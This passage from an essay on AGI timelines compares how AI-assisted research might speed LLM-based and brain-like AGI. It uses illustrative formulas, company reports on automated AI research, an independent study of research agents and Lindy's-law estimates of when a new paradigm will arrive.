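A system that could assemble a theory of the cortex from thousands of papers would probably also be good at machine-learning research, where its ideas would be much easier to test. It could train a small model with a proposed change and score it the same day, without animals or microscopes.

The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that, without AI's help, LLM-based AGI is 10 years away and brain-like AGI is 12. Now let AI do 80% of the language-model research ten times as fast, but only 30% of the neuroscience. LLM-based AGI would then arrive in 2.8 years and brain-like AGI in 8.8, so the same tools would have widened the gap from two years to six. If atlases and digital twins allowed AI to speed up 80% of the neuroscience too, the figures would be 2.8 and 3.4 years. (All these inputs are invented, and 80% may be too high for language models, because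 the largest training runs still take a lot of time and computing power.)

Some brain researchers are building tools for machine learning. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a set of agents, made with support from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, that turn a person's hypothesis into a draft paper. Their current emphasis is the theory of machine learning, not the brain.

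Anthropic and OpenAI say their models already do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it now has an "automated research intern" which, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic had its own models do the rating. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

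An independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence of average performance, and the models have improved since. Still, if agents are better at engineering than at judging what a result means, they will help most in fields where quick tests can replace some of that judgment, which include machine learning but not most of neuroscience.

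If LLM-based AGI comes first, the date of brain-like AGI will matter less. The first AGI could search for the cortical learning algorithm if people still wanted to find it, and it could design better experiments as well as read the existing literature.

### If language models stall

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI, and he doesn't think language models will scale that far. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* points out that AGI needn't be far away even if language models level off before reaching it, because 10 or 20 years is long enough for people to invent, refine and scale up techniques that don't exist yet.

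*New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts numbers on a similar argument. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the wait for the next event tends to be about as long as the time since the last one. If $a$ years have passed so far, the probability that the wait ends within the next $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important idea within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so there is a 25% chance of an idea as important as that within about five years.

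But the answer depends on when one starts counting. Mountcastle proposed a common cortical operation in the 1970s, and people have been looking for it for about half a century. With $a = 50$, the 25% point comes after about 17 years and the even-odds point after 50. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued along these lines that we could relax if language models fizzled out, because neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found a core algorithm, and a stall in language models wouldn't bring that discovery any closer.

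That reader's argument leaves out the help that language models could give even if they stopped improving. Existing models can write code, search the literature and run simulations, so a laboratory could still use them to test published learning rules at scale.

The stall would have to come after models become useful for studying the cortex, though, and before they are so close to AGI that the brain isn't needed. Models that can make discoveries of this size by themselves may already be that close. The reader who saw a stall as a relief also thought that a model would have to surpass a human researcher before it could invent a better paradigm, which would leave almost no room between the two points.

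Harris's equation suggests that there is more room than that. The model that found it was far from a complete researcher. It did the trial and error, and people did everything else. Help like this would probably speed up synthesis by a factor closer to 2.3 than to 10, counting the time people spend checking. If brain-like AGI were 20 years away without this help, a factor of 2.3 would shorten the wait to about 17 years if synthesis is 30% of the work, and to about 11 if it is 80%.
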